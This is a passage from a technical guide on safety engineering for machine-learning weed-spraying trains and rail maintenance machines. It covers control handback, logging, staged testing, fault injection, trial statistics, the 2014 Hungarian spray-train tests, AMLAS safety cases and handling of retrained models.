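Displays should show what a person cannot easily see from the cab. For a spraying train, this could be the share of nozzles that opened over the last 100 m, with a sound if that share suddenly rises from 5% to 60%. But each screen also draws attention away from the view outside. Cogan and colleagues cite research showing that drivers watch the track less when their signals appear on a display in the cab.

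These measures can restore part of the benefit, mainly for faults that last long enough for a person to notice. They do not give a person time to stop a single wrong spray or a one-second squeeze, so designers should rely on interlocks for those faults and treat the supervisor as additional protection.

### Handing control back

Switching from manual back to automatic control can cause a sudden movement if the controller still holds an old command. Suppose an operator lowers a blade by 20 cm in manual mode while the automatic controller still has the raised position as its target. The blade jumps up when the operator switches back. To prevent this, the controller should track the blade's actual position during manual work and start from there. Switching to manual control can also cause a sudden movement if the joystick is off centre, so the joystick should have no effect until the operator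 returns it to the middle.

On a heavy machine, a safe handback could follow this order:

1. The operator stops the tool and releases the manual controls.
2. The controller deletes all waiting commands and reads the tool's position from the sensors.
3. The display shows the next movement, and the operator checks that nobody is near the tool.
4. The operator presses a separate start button.
5. The machine sounds a warning and makes its first movement slowly.

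A spraying train has to discard commands for plants it photographed before the stop. If its cameras are 30 to 50 m ahead of the nozzles, it leaves a similar length of track untreated after the restart. The system should record this gap so that the railway can treat it later.

Control can also be transferred gradually. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 32 drivers in a car simulator, who shared control with the automation during the takeover. Safety improved overall, but when another vehicle braked suddenly, drivers differed more and some reported a higher mental workload. A car often has to hand over control while moving, but a tamper can usually stop first, which makes it obvious who is in control.

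### What the machine should log

After an incident, investigators need to reconstruct what the machine did and what the person could have known. The log should contain:

- every change of mode, with the time, the position and whoever or whatever triggered it
- the model's request, the state of each interlock and the measured response of the actuator
- what the display showed, including warnings and the age of any remote picture
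- each confirmation, veto, manual command and stop, with its timing
- interruptions of the link, and the versions of the model, software and map in use.

All devices need synchronized clocks. If the camera's clock is half a second ahead of the stop button's, the log may show the supervisor reacting before the fault was visible. A separate recorder should store the data, so that a crash of the model's computer does not erase the last few seconds.

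The log is also useful when nothing has gone wrong. If it shows that a tamper operator confirms most plans within 0.3 seconds of seeing them, the operator is probably not checking them. A railway that finds this pattern should change the task or the display before relying on confirmation as a protection.

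## Testing before deployment

No single test can show that a whole control loop will treat the right plants and leave everything else alone, so engineers usually test in stages. They start with recorded images and add real equipment step by step, so that they find most mistakes on a computer or a closed track. To judge the results, they need to measure what the machine does to the track, which the usual image-recognition scores don't capture.

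### Measures for the whole loop

Five measures cover most of what a railway needs to know about a spraying train:

- **Hit rate** is the share of the weeds present that the machine treats.
- **False actuation rate** is how often a nozzle opens with no weed beneath it.
- **Position error** is the distance between the target and the place where the treatment lands.
- **End-to-end delay** is the time from the camera's exposure to the herbicide reaching the ground.
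- **Time to safe state** is the time from the start of a fault, or from a stop command, until the machine has reached its safe state.

Suppliers can define these terms in ways that make a machine look more effective than it is. *Design of a six wheel suspension and a three-axis linear actuation mechanism* (2025) describes a laser-weeding robot and defines hit rate as the share of *detected* weeds that the laser eliminates. The robot detected 167 of 193 weeds, or 86.5%. If the laser killed a hypothetical 95% of those, the hit rate would be 95%, but only 82% of all the weeds would be dead.

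False actuations should also be counted per kilometre, which makes lines easier to compare than a percentage of all openings, because the percentage depends on the number of weeds. Five false openings per kilometre make up 5% of all openings on a kilometre with 95 weeds, but half of them on one with five weeds.

A measurement that stops too early can understate the delay. Fraunhofer IPM's figure of a tenth of a second for its detector covers only the time until the command is sent to the nozzles, so it leaves out the delay in the valves and pipes. Time to safe state must be measured from when the fault occurs, because the fault can cause harm before a monitor detects it.

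### Why image accuracy is not enough

In *Application-Specific Evaluation of a Weed-Detection Algorithm for Plant-Specific Spraying*, Ruigrok, van Henten and colleagues (2020) tested a farm robot in three ways. The robot sprayed leftover potato plants in a field of sugar beet. It had to eliminate more than 95% of the potatoes while killing fewer than 5% of the beets.

| What the team evaluated | Potatoes found or sprayed | Beets wrongly targeted or sprayed |
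|---|---|---|
| Each image separately | 57% | Not measured |
| Each plant, combining its images | 83% | 1% |
| The robot in the field | 96% | 3% |

The robot met both requirements in the field, but the team would have rejected it on its image score alone. The images overlapped, so the camera photographed a plant up to three times, and one detection was enough to open the nozzle. The nozzles also sprayed strips about 10 cm wide, which probably killed some undetected potatoes next to detected ones. But the wide strips also hit beets close to the sprayed potatoes, and these made up about half of the beets sprayed.

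The field result can also be worse than the image score. Ahmadi, Halstead and colleagues' *BonnBot-I Plus* (2024) tested a weeding robot whose four nozzles slide sideways to reach each weed. It attributes a loss of 14.7% to the vision system and a further 11.66% to planning the nozzles' movements, which a test of the detector would not have revealed.

Position error can do more damage than either. Suppose a hot-water train travels at 40 km/h and detects 960 of 1,000 weeds. Each jet treats 30 cm of track, so it hits a weed if its centre lands within 15 cm of the plant. The landing points are normally distributed around their average, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. The valves open 9 milliseconds later than the software assumes, which shifts every jet by 10 cm.

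| System | Weeds detected | Weeds treated |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 960 | 658 |
| With a better model | 990 | 678 |
| With the valve timing corrected | 960 | 832 |

The original system detects 96% of the weeds but treats only 66% of them. It also fires 302 jets at the wrong spot, and in an image test, all of these would count as correct detections. Correcting the 9-millisecond error helps far more than improving the model. Engineers can find such an error by measuring where the treatment lands. The laser robot used a second camera to locate the laser spot, and the average error was 1.54 mm even at only 1.5 km/h.

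### The test stages

The table lists six stages, with suggested criteria in the last column. The numerical limits for those criteria should be fixed before each test starts.

| Stage | What is real | Result that could allow the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Held-back images | The learned model and the pictures | Missed and false detections stay within limits on lines, dates and lighting absent from the training images |
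| Simulation | The control software | No scenario leads to spraying in a no-spray area, and a simulated run matches a recorded one |
| Controller on a bench | The controller and its software | Every injected fault leads to the safe state in time |
| Closed test site | The whole machine | Hits, false actuations and position errors stay within limits at every speed and in all lighting |
| Shadow running | The machine on a working line, with its valves or tools disabled | The model's requests match what people find on sampled stretches, and the interlocks block every request in a protected area |
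| Supervised live work | Everything, within narrow operating limits | The weeds die and the crew can explain every unexpected event |

### Recorded images and simulation

Developers hold some labelled images back from training and test the finished model on them. This shows which plants, ballast and lighting the model handles badly, and is easy enough to repeat for every new version. It does not test timing, valves or spray.

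The images held back for testing need to come from different lines and dates than the training images. Some of the potato robot's training images came from the trial field two weeks before the trial, so its good result is weak evidence that it would work as well on other farms.

Developers can also use the same test images too often. Suppose they test 20 versions of a model on images that contain 200 weeds, and each version has a true recall of 90%. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best of the 20 would score about 94% by luck. Developers can avoid this inflated score by testing the chosen version on a final set of images that nobody has used before.

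Each test score applies only to the detection threshold used in the test, so a railway that changes the threshold afterwards is running the system at a setting the test did not cover. John Deere's targeted sprayer, for example, has five sensitivity settings, and the field study *commercial sprayer efficiency for application success on targeted weeds* notes that no published work had examined how they affect which weeds the machine detects and sprays.

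In a simulation, software models the train, the track and the nozzles. Engineers can run thousands of approaches to a no-spray area with different speeds, valve delays and satellite positioning errors. They can also find the limits of movement planning. For example, a nozzle that slides at 1 m/s needs 0.2 seconds to reach a weed 20 cm to the side. If the weed is also 10 cm further along the row, a robot moving at 0.4 m/s takes 0.25 seconds to reach it, which gives the nozzle enough time. At 0.6 m/s, the nozzle has only 0.17 seconds and misses the weed.

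A simulation cannot reveal faults that its builders did not model. If the simulated valves always open after the same delay, no run will show a valve that sticks in cold weather. Engineers can look for such gaps by replaying a recorded journey in the simulation and comparing the simulated spray positions with the real ones.

### The controller on a bench

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the real controller to simulated equipment. A computer feeds it camera images, wheel pulses and satellite positions, and records when the controller switches each valve. This can reveal late commands, wrong units and an output that stays on after a restart. At 111 nozzle decisions a second, a train's controller makes about 4 million in ten hours, so a long run can expose a timing fault that occurs once in a million decisions.

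The bench is also the best place for fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause faults and check how the system responds. They can disable a watchdog or feed in a false position without endangering anyone.

| Injected fault | Correct response | Design mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The camera keeps sending the same image | The nozzles close | The program checks that an image arrived but not that it is new |
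| The satellite receiver repeats its last position with new time stamps | The nozzles close when the wheel sensor disagrees | Several interlocks depend on one receiver |
| A "close" command gets lost | The valve closes when the "open" command expires | The valve stays open until it receives another command |
| The supply voltage drops briefly | The valves close and stay closed | The computer freezes while the valves still have power |
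| Liquid flows although every valve should be closed | The main valve closes | The controller ignores the flow meter |

Engineers should repeat each fault at different moments, because the response time varies and the system must be judged by its slowest response. For example, a program might reset a 200-millisecond watchdog every 60 milliseconds. If the program freezes immediately after a reset, the watchdog cuts the power 200 milliseconds later, but if the program freezes just before the next reset, it cuts the power after only about 140 milliseconds.

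Fault injection tests only the faults that somebody thought of. Combinations of faults are also hard to cover, since 20 single faults make 190 pairs, and the response to each pair may depend on the operating mode. Engineers have to use the hazard analysis to choose which combinations to test. Bench tests also leave out pressure, wear and the spray.

Two student projects with the Swiss Federal Railways dealt with the stage between testing software alone and testing a full train. In one of them, *Software-System für das SBB Heisswasser-Spritzfahrzeug*, Dueggeli (2021) examined an existing open-source program for the railway's hot-water vehicle. He concluded that it would probably not be precise enough and advised the railway to develop its own.

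Segat (2021) designed a road-legal test rig based on an e-bike. Its computer stores a map of weed positions, and when satellite positioning shows that the bike is crossing one, the computer opens solenoid valves that mark the ground with water. A camera records the marks, so engineers can measure how accuracy changes with speed. The rig doesn't use the plant detector, so any error must come from the map, the positioning or the valves. It can't reproduce the train's long pipes or vibration.

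### The Hungarian tests of a weed-seeking train

The most detailed published test of a spraying train took place on a closed track near Deszk in southern Hungary in August 2014. The Hungarian contractor G&G built the train and commissioned the University of Pannonia and the Julius Kühn-Institut, Germany's federal research centre for cultivated plants, to test it. The train detects shades of green from the front of the locomotive and sprays nine strips independently, across a total width of 8.06 m. Neither of the two published accounts describes a learned model.

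No approved standard existed, so the researchers developed their own procedure. Wegener, Rautmann and colleagues (2015), in *Testing of weed seeking systems for spray trains*, describe it. Weeks beforehand, the team killed all the plants along 2 km of track. They marked out three test tracks of 150 m each and laid out pieces of artificial turf from 3 × 3 cm to 30 × 40 cm, with paper beside them to show where the spray landed. They then ran five tests:

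1. To measure sensitivity, the train passed 50 targets at 40 and 60 km/h, spraying plain water onto paper that changes colour when wet.
2. To find where spraying started and stopped, the team laid filter paper for 4 m before and 4 m behind the targets and used dyed water. This test and the next used 95 targets.
3. To check the width of each strip, they looked at the spray across the track, including what happened when a target lay between two strips.
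4. To measure the effect of light, they repeated the runs at five times between 6:40 a.m. and 9:50 p.m.
5. To test the location shut-off, they programmed a 150 m stretch as a no-spray area and looked at where the spray stopped and restarted.

In *Testing of work quality characteristics of real-time precision application technology*, Pályi, László and colleagues report figures from tests in which people judged the results by eye and compared them with the computer's own maps of weeds and spraying.

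| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Targets of 3 × 3 cm | 3 of 11 hit at 40 km/h, 1 of 11 at 60 km/h |
| Targets of 5 × 5 cm or larger, sensitivity test | All hit at 40 km/h, 96.2% across both speeds |
| Targets of 5 × 5 cm or larger, different lighting, 40 km/h | 92.8% hit on average, 98.5% at dusk |
| Spray before and behind a target | 3 to 4 m at 40 km/h |
| Start and end of the no-spray area | Within 0.1 to 0.4 m |

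The lighting test shows why one good run is not enough. In the sensitivity test, the train hit every target of at least 5 × 5 cm at 40 km/h, but the average hit rate fell to 92.8% when the team included other times of day. The train missed the most targets at dawn, facing the light. At 60 km/h, the sensitivity figures imply a hit rate of about 92%, assuming equal numbers of targets at each speed. The team didn't run the lighting test at 60 km/h, so the results don't show how the train performs at that speed against a low sun.

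The high hit rate also depended on generous spraying, which hides position errors but uses more herbicide. The paper extended only 4 m in each direction, so a longer overrun would have gone past its end.

The shut-off was much more precise. A vehicle at 40 km/h travels 0.4 m in 36 milliseconds, so the controller must have allowed for the valve delay. However, the test used a good satellite signal and a correct map, so it doesn't show what happens when the signal is poor or the map is wrong.

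The largest gap is the false actuation rate, which neither account gives. The system often sprayed where the team had laid no target, usually because of litter, leaves or sprouting weeds. Pályi and colleagues blame the preparation of the track. That is fair for sprouting weeds, which the train should spray, but spraying litter is an error.

The targets were also unrealistic. Wegener and colleagues report that the sensor often reacted to real green objects smaller than 5 cm, although it rarely or never detected artificial turf of that size. They recommend three-dimensional targets. The problem could be worse for a learned model, because one trained on photographs of thistles cannot be expected to recognise a square of artificial turf. Testing such a model requires living plants, or replicas that the developers have shown to produce the same response.

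Wegener and colleagues call the tests extensive, complex and expensive. The tests were not fully independent because G&G supplied the materials and staff, but the outside researchers still reported the weak results.

### Later guidance and standards

The voluntary 2016 inspection guidance by Balsari and colleagues contains a shorter version of the procedure. Inspectors lay ten targets of about 5 × 5 cm in each strip, at least 5 m apart. The train passes at its normal working speed at dawn, noon, dusk and night, and should detect and spray 90% of the targets overall.

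An overall pass mark can hide a serious fault. A train with nine strips is tested on 360 targets over the four runs, and it still reaches 90% if it misses 36. All 36 misses could be among the 40 targets in one strip, which would make that strip almost useless, or among the 90 targets at dawn. A railway can avoid this by requiring a minimum hit rate for each strip and each lighting condition.

The pass mark also sets no limit on false actuations, so a train with every nozzle stuck open would hit all the targets. Inspectors would notice the fault from the paper they lay for 2.5 m before and behind each target, but the guidance does not state how much spray on that paper is too much.

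Inspectors of farm sprayers have a similar problem. *Sprayer Test for Spot-Sprayers*, by Anken, Kramer and Kole, describes tests of a 156-nozzle sprayer that recognises individual plants. One test used a printed QR code as the target, so it checked only whether the nozzles opened and closed in the right place. The inspectors list testing the camera system as an unsolved problem. They also want a software test mode that holds the nozzles open while they measure the flow, but this mode would bypass the detector.

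Self-driving machines are even newer to inspectors. In Wegener's *New spraying technologies and their impact on control of sprayers in use*, the Julius Kühn-Institut notes that no autonomous field-spraying robot had yet come up for inspection in Germany.

ISO's *Agricultural and forestry machinery*, a planned international standard registered as a new project on May 28, 2026, will specify how to test the accuracy, deposition and product savings of targeted sprayers. It will not fill the gap, because it covers only boom sprayers in row crops and applies only once the machine has successfully detected a target. A railway could use its methods for measuring spray but would still need its own test of detection.

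Closed-site tests can also measure spray drift, which image tests cannot. Andersson, Barthelemy and Cederlund, in *An investigation of spray drift deposition of glyphosate*, measured it beside a spraying train in four field experiments. The average deposit fell from 1,800 grams per hectare to around 5 within a metre of the sprayed area. They consider effects on vegetation likely within 1 metre and unlikely beyond 1.5 metres. The deposit figures are averages, so a railway should still test in the strongest wind in which it intends to spray.

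### Shadow running and the first live work

In shadow running, the system travels on a working line and records its commands without carrying them out. This can continue for months and exposes the system to real dirt, local plants, tunnels and gaps in the satellite signal. Engineers can count how often the model commands spraying in a protected area and check whether the interlocks would have stopped it.

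The recordings do not show which weeds the model missed, so people have to check a sample of the pictures, including some in which the model found no weeds. Shadow running also does not test what happens after the command, such as valve delays and position errors.

Shadow running suits a spraying train better than a tamper. The train's nozzles are behind its cameras, so spraying would not change the next picture. A tamper moves the track and the stones as it works. If the operator treats one sleeper differently than the model would have, the model's later decisions are based on track that it would not have produced, so shadow running can fairly test the model's single decisions but not a whole series of them.

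Supervised live work is the first stage that shows whether the treatment kills the plants. A cautious railway might start with one product on one line, at no more than 40 km/h, in daylight and away from water. It also needs legal permission for the trial. The crew can leave short stretches untreated for comparison and return after a few weeks to count the surviving plants. If the results are good, the railway can relax one limit at a time, because changing speed, lighting and region together would make it hard to find the cause of any new errors.

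Live work also shows how the crew use the machine, such as whether they override it or ignore its warnings. It is unlikely to reveal rare hazards, because a few weeks of work may not contain any.

### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers usually look for the value of *p* at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

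- (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1% per demand.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so supporting the same claim takes about 4,700 trials. If the developers fix the cause, they have a new system and, strictly, must start the count again. Even a system that fails in only 0.05% of trials, half the permitted rate, has just a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

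The rule also applies to hours. To show a rate of at most one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit of PL d, testers need about 3 million hours without such a failure. That is 342 years of continuous running for one machine, or 15 years for a fleet of 100 machines that each work 2,000 hours a year.

Real fleets fall far short of this. Envu reports that its British trains have treated more than 20,000 miles since 2022, which is about 540 hours at 60 km/h. Even if nobody had recorded a dangerous failure in that time, the upper bound on the failure rate would be one every 180 hours, more than 50 times the highest rate allowed in the weakest band, PL a. A lower speed would mean more hours, but not enough to change the conclusion.

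The rule is much more practical for the working function. Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen pictures in which the model found nothing, and none contains a weed. Then at most about 1% of all such pictures from that run contain one. If the run produced 50,000 such pictures, up to about 500 could show a missed weed, which a railway may well accept.

### Why successive images are not independent

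If each picture covers 1 m of track, a train at 50 km/h takes 3,000 pictures in less than four minutes. They show the same weather, the same ballast and the same smear on the lens. If the model can handle these conditions, it will probably get nearly all the pictures right, but that is weak evidence of how well it would work on a wet evening on another line.

Statisticians estimate the loss of information with an effective sample size:

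effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

Here *n* is the total number of pictures, *m* is the number from each stretch of track, and *r* is the correlation between results from the same stretch. Suppose the 3,000 pictures come from 30 stretches, with 100 from each, and *r* is 0.3 (an invented value). They provide only as much information as about 98 independent pictures, and the upper bound is 3.1% instead of 0.1%. Taking 1,000 pictures on each stretch raises the effective number only to about 100. Adding pictures from new stretches, seasons and weather helps much more.

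A test without failures gives no information about *r*, so developers have to either estimate it from earlier tests in which the model made mistakes or cautiously count each stretch as one trial.

### Staged tests and evidence from the design

Testers can save time by staging rare events. If a person enters a tamper's danger zone once every 1,000 working hours, observing 3,000 such events takes 3 million hours. Staging an approach with a dummy every two minutes takes 100 hours. If the machine stops all 3,000 times, it misses at most 0.1% of approaches, or about one per million working hours.

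That claim applies only to approaches similar to those staged in the tests. Sending the same upright dummy along the same path 3,000 times is closer to one trial than to 3,000. Testers have to vary the dummy, its path and the conditions, and should draw some cases from accident reports. The calculation also excludes brake and valve failures, which need separate evidence.

Staged trials have limits too. Suppose a person detector works beside a tool that people approach ten times an hour. As calculated earlier, it can miss no more than one approach in ten million if it is to stay below the PL d limit. Showing that would take 30 million trials without a miss, or 57 years of testing at one trial a minute.

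For rates this low, engineers rely on evidence from the design. A spring-closed valve has few ways to fail, and its manufacturer may have failure data from thousands of identical valves. Engineers can inject a fault to confirm that the stop circuit cuts the power, then add up the failure rates of the circuit's parts. Nobody can break a neural network down into parts with known failure rates. Keeping the network out of the safety function therefore greatly reduces the testing a railway needs before it can use the machine.

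### What operators publish

The Hungarian tests come closest to a complete published trial by an operator, because G&G both built the train and ran it. Pályi and colleagues conclude that the train meets the requirements for its work, but they list no numerical limits set in advance, and the 90% pass mark appeared two years later.

According to Balsari and colleagues, the most common contracts in Italy require the contractor to eliminate 90% of the weeds within a set width. This is stricter than hitting 90% of them with herbicide. If a train hits 90% of the weeds and the herbicide kills 95% of those, only 85.5% die and the contractor misses the requirement.

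Published accounts of newer systems give less detail. Envu shows a photograph of its weeding system during a field trial and reports a top speed and a herbicide saving, but no hit rate, false actuation rate or pass mark. PLCnext Community reports the timing that the Swiss hot-water train needs, but no measurements of where the water landed.

Soelter (2024) describes a German project that developed a hot-water prototype for urban tracks, with a camera and AI to recognise the plants. The project sensibly planned a function test followed by practical trials, but the plan does not show how well the prototype performed.

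Suppliers may well hold better data than they publish. Before signing a contract, a railway can ask for this data, including the results for each strip, speed and lighting condition, and the number of times the nozzles opened over bare ballast. It can also repeat a small part of the Hungarian procedure. A one-night test on a closed siding, using forty live potted plants and a roll of filter paper, would be enough to reveal a strip that doesn't spray or a valve that opens a metre late.

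## The safety case and changes after deployment

After testing a spraying train, a railway has test reports, a hazard analysis, wiring diagrams and certificates, but none of these shows by itself that the train is safe enough to use. A safety case connects them in an argument that it is. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety case as an organised argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe for one specific use in one specific environment. If the machine or its environment changes, some of that evidence may no longer apply.

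### A short safety case for a spraying train

The top claim could be that the train can treat the listed lines, within its operating limits, without unacceptable risk to people, water or neighbouring land. The safety case then needs a criterion for "unacceptable", which could be that the train puts no more herbicide into protected areas than the train it replaces.

The operating limits might be a top speed of 50 km/h, a maximum wind speed, one herbicide, a no-spray map less than a month old and a supervisor aboard. The hazards are herbicide reaching water, people or land beyond the railway. The table breaks the top claim into smaller ones.

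| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers the serious dangers | Hazard analysis, accident reports, interviews with crews | Some dangers appear only in service |
| The nozzles stay closed in no-spray areas | Injected faults, runs on a closed track, a check of the map | Satellite reception in cuttings |
| The nozzles close when someone enters the danger zone | Failure data for the whole chain, staged approaches | People outside the zone, such as children behind a fence |
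| The spray stays within the treated strip | Drift measurements at the highest permitted wind speed | Sudden gusts |
| The learned model finds weeds and rarely reports bare ballast | Unseen test images, trials with living plants | Plants and ballast missing from the tests |
| The supervisor can end a faulty run | Timed stops | Faults that the supervisor is slow to notice |

Each doubt should lead to a further test, a tighter limit or something to monitor. For example, the railway could deal with the doubt about children by adding playgrounds to the no-spray map.

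The safety argument relies mainly on the interlocks, but the model still affects the risk, because the interlocks have to act more often if the model requests more openings beside streams.

Engineers often draw such arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses separate shapes for claims, reasoning, assumptions and evidence. The diagram makes it easy to spot a claim with no evidence beneath it, but harder to spot one whose evidence is weak.

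### How AMLAS links a hazard to the model

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of the safety case that concerns a learned model. Engineers work through its six stages alongside development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. The last column of the table applies the same stages to an invented requirement for a spraying train, where needless spray could wash into a drain.

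| Stage | Stop-sign detector | Weed detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Find a sign within 80 m in 95% of frames, because a missed sign could cause a collision | Cause at most two false openings per kilometre |
| 2. Model requirements | Reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90 in the expected rain, fog and glare | Report a weed in at most one in 500 pictures of bare ballast, each covering 1 m, in all permitted conditions |
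| 3. Data | Remove German signs that British roads do not use, and add artificial pictures of heavy rain | Collect pictures of litter, moss and wet ballast from the listed lines |
| 4. Learning | Choose between candidate models by weighing missed signs against false ones | Choose a model and threshold, and record why |
| 5. Verification | Find how much fog the model tolerates before it falls below 0.90 | Find how dark or wet the ballast can be before the model breaks its limit |
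| 6. Deployment | Repeat the tests after compressing the model for the car's computer | Repeat the tests on the train's computer, with its own camera |

A reviewer can use this chain to trace a particular set of pictures back to the hazard that made it necessary. If the model fails on wet ballast in stage 5, the developers can return to stage 3 for more pictures, or the railway can restrict spraying to dry days.

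The safety argument can still fail at each step where one requirement is translated into another. A mean average precision of 0.90 does not guarantee that the detector finds the sign in 95% of frames, and Paterson and colleagues accept that engineers have to demonstrate this separately. For a nozzle, counting false openings at the chosen threshold is a more direct measure than mean average precision.

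Complete data is also hard to collect. The stop-sign example lists six features, such as rain, fog and damage to the sign, with three or four levels each. That makes 1,728 combinations, and the example requires pictures of every viable one.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that engineers have already identified the system's hazards correctly. Paterson and colleagues also list open questions, including how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to keep the evidence valid throughout the system's life. Some researchers have applied the method in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for a car's pedestrian emergency brake and explains that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

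Nobody appears to have published an AMLAS case for a maintenance machine. The nearest railway work comes from safe.trAIn, a German project on driverless regional trains. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses a safe.trAIn model that marks which pixels in a camera image show the track. The paper's method starts from known weaknesses of AI and turns each into requirements that engineers can verify. A railway could use a list of these weaknesses to check whether its hazard-based analysis has missed something.

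### Can a safety case rationalise a decision already made?

The people who write a safety case often work for a company that has already decided to sell or run the machine. This gives them a reason to look for evidence that supports the top claim and to explain away evidence that does not. When the document is long and has a neat diagram, readers can then mistake a commercial decision for an engineering conclusion.

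Templates can make a safety case easier to prepare. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) notes that most of the studies it cites on such patterns emphasise reusing argument structures, partly to save effort. Paterson and colleagues warn that inappropriate reuse can be dangerous. A supplier could copy the argument for a farm sprayer to use for a train and overlook that the train cannot steer around a stream. A reviewer also cannot check every step by logic alone. *The missing link* (2021) points out that rigour is hard to ensure when an argument uses informal reasoning.

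The usual reply is independent review. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes a template for "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false. A defeater for the claim that the nozzles stay closed near water could be that the satellite receiver keeps repeating an old position. The supplier must then either show that the train handles this fault or narrow the claim. The project team held two workshops on defeaters with British defence staff and outside experts from the United States and Germany.

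AMLAS also requires verification to be sufficiently independent of development. Developers must not see the verification data, because they might otherwise tune the model to those particular images without improving it in general. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independence for more critical models, up to verification by a separate team or organisation.

Independent review answers the objection only if the reviewer can still change the outcome. A reviewer who arrives after the railway has bought ten trains will be under pressure to approve them, and one the supplier pays and can replace may be too lenient. The railway should therefore appoint the reviewer early, fix the pass criteria before the tests and let the reviewer block a release. It can also check whether the safety case has led to a redesign, a repeated test or a tighter operating limit. If months of analysis led to none of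 these, the case may well have been written to justify a decision already made.

### When evidence expires

A test result applies to a particular machine in particular conditions. The table shows which evidence loses its force after some common changes.

| Change | Evidence in doubt | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | All detection results, and processing time if the model is larger | Unseen images for each kind of plant, recorded journeys, timing |
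| New camera | Detection results and the calculated position of plants | Pictures of the same plants from both cameras, position error on a closed track |
| New type of valve | Delay, position error and the distance needed to stop spraying | Bench timing, then the start and end of a no-spray area |
| Another route | Detection of local plants, the map and satellite reception | Local images, a journey with the valves disabled, a check of the map |
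| Another season | Detection at that growth stage and in that light | Newly labelled pictures from that season |

The retest should cover whatever the change affects. A slower valve, for example, shifts the spray but leaves the old image tests valid. A new camera affects much more. In the stop-sign example, the argument for using pictures from a different camera is that it has comparable performance and the same resolution. This is weak evidence, because two cameras with the same resolution can still produce different colours and blur.

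Evidence can also go out of date when nobody has changed the machine. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish several kinds of drift. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as darker ballast after a wet autumn. Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. On a railway, this would happen if managers decided to keep a flowering plant that the model had learned to treat as a weed.

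Railways are not used to frequent changes. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance*, explain that they update safety-critical software only every few months or years, because assessing it again takes so long. A learned model is likely to need more frequent updates because its training data cannot cover every situation. Zeller and colleagues propose an automated process in which each test adds evidence to a digital safety case, followed by an independent assessment before release. The proposal is an outline, and much of the automation it needs is still an open challenge. (Whether a change counts as a substantial modification is a separate, legal question.)

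### A retrained model that gets worse on a rare plant

In this invented case, a railway uses species recognition to find ordinary weeds and giant hogweed, an invasive plant whose sap can burn skin. The supplier retrains the model with thousands of new pictures, but hardly any show hogweed. The railway then tests the old and new versions on the same 10,000 plants.

| Plant | Number in the test | Found by the earlier version | Found by the retrained version |
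|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeds | 9,800 | 9,016 (92%) | 9,310 (95%) |
| Giant hogweed | 200 | 180 (90%) | 150 (75%) |
| All plants | 10,000 | 9,196 (92.0%) | 9,460 (94.6%) |

The retrained model raises the overall detection rate by 2.6 percentage points. It misses 294 fewer ordinary weeds but 30 more hogweed plants (50 instead of 20), so it is the better choice only if missing a hogweed plant is less than 9.8 times as bad as missing an ordinary weed. Missing one is probably worse than that, because hogweed can injure track workers.

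To check whether the decline is real, the railway should compare the two versions plant by plant. If the retrained model misses 35 hogweed plants that the earlier version found, and finds five that it missed, the decline is very unlikely to be due to chance. But with only 20 hogweed plants in the test, the same detection rates could come from four new misses and one new find, which could easily happen by chance. The test therefore needs enough examples of each rare but important plant, even if that makes hogweed far more common in the test than on the track.

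The release criteria should set a minimum for each important plant as well as for the average. Hawkins and colleagues describe five candidate models that all pass the minimum for every class, but each is best at a different class. Choosing between them still requires a trade-off, and the best choice may differ between town and country.

In the hogweed case, the supplier could retrain the model with more hogweed pictures or lower the detection threshold for hogweed. Either change creates a new version that needs testing. Meanwhile, the railway can keep the earlier version on lines where hogweed grows.

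### Releasing a new version and going back

The release can follow a shortened version of the test stages:

1. Engineers run the old and new models on the same recorded journeys and repeat the affected bench tests.
2. The new model does shadow running on a working train, while the old one operates the valves.
3. One train sprays with the new model on a familiar line, away from water.
4. The railway extends the release to a few trains and then to the whole fleet.

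Running both models on the same pictures greatly reduces the work in the second step. If the models agree on 49,000 of 50,000 pictures, people need to label only the other 1,000 to compare them. This shows which model is better, but not how good either one is, because both may miss the same weeds.

The railway should decide in advance what will stop the release. For example, it could go back to the earlier version if false openings exceed two per kilometre or the new model falls below the minimum for hogweed. Otherwise, a manager who has announced the upgrade may be tempted to wait for better results.

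To return to an earlier version, the railway needs the old model file and a record of everything it was tested with, including the threshold, program libraries, camera settings and valve timing. Zheng and colleagues similarly recommend versioning the specifications that connect a model to the rest of a system, and updating them when the model, its data or its operating conditions change.

If the crew fitted a new camera along with the new model, reinstalling the old model creates an untested combination. The crew should keep the no-spray map up to date, because an older map may lack a recently protected water source. They should switch versions only when the train is stationary and its nozzles are closed, and should practise doing so before they need it. If the old version has a known security flaw, the train may have to stop spraying instead.

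### Monitoring in the field

Runtime monitors react within seconds, whereas field monitoring looks for changes over weeks or months. Four measurements are particularly useful on a spraying train.

**Intervention rate** is how often supervisors stop or correct the system. If they normally intervene twice per 1,000 km and an update doesn't change that rate, the chance of six or more interventions in the first 1,000 km after the update is less than 2%. A falling rate is harder to interpret, because supervisors may have stopped checking.

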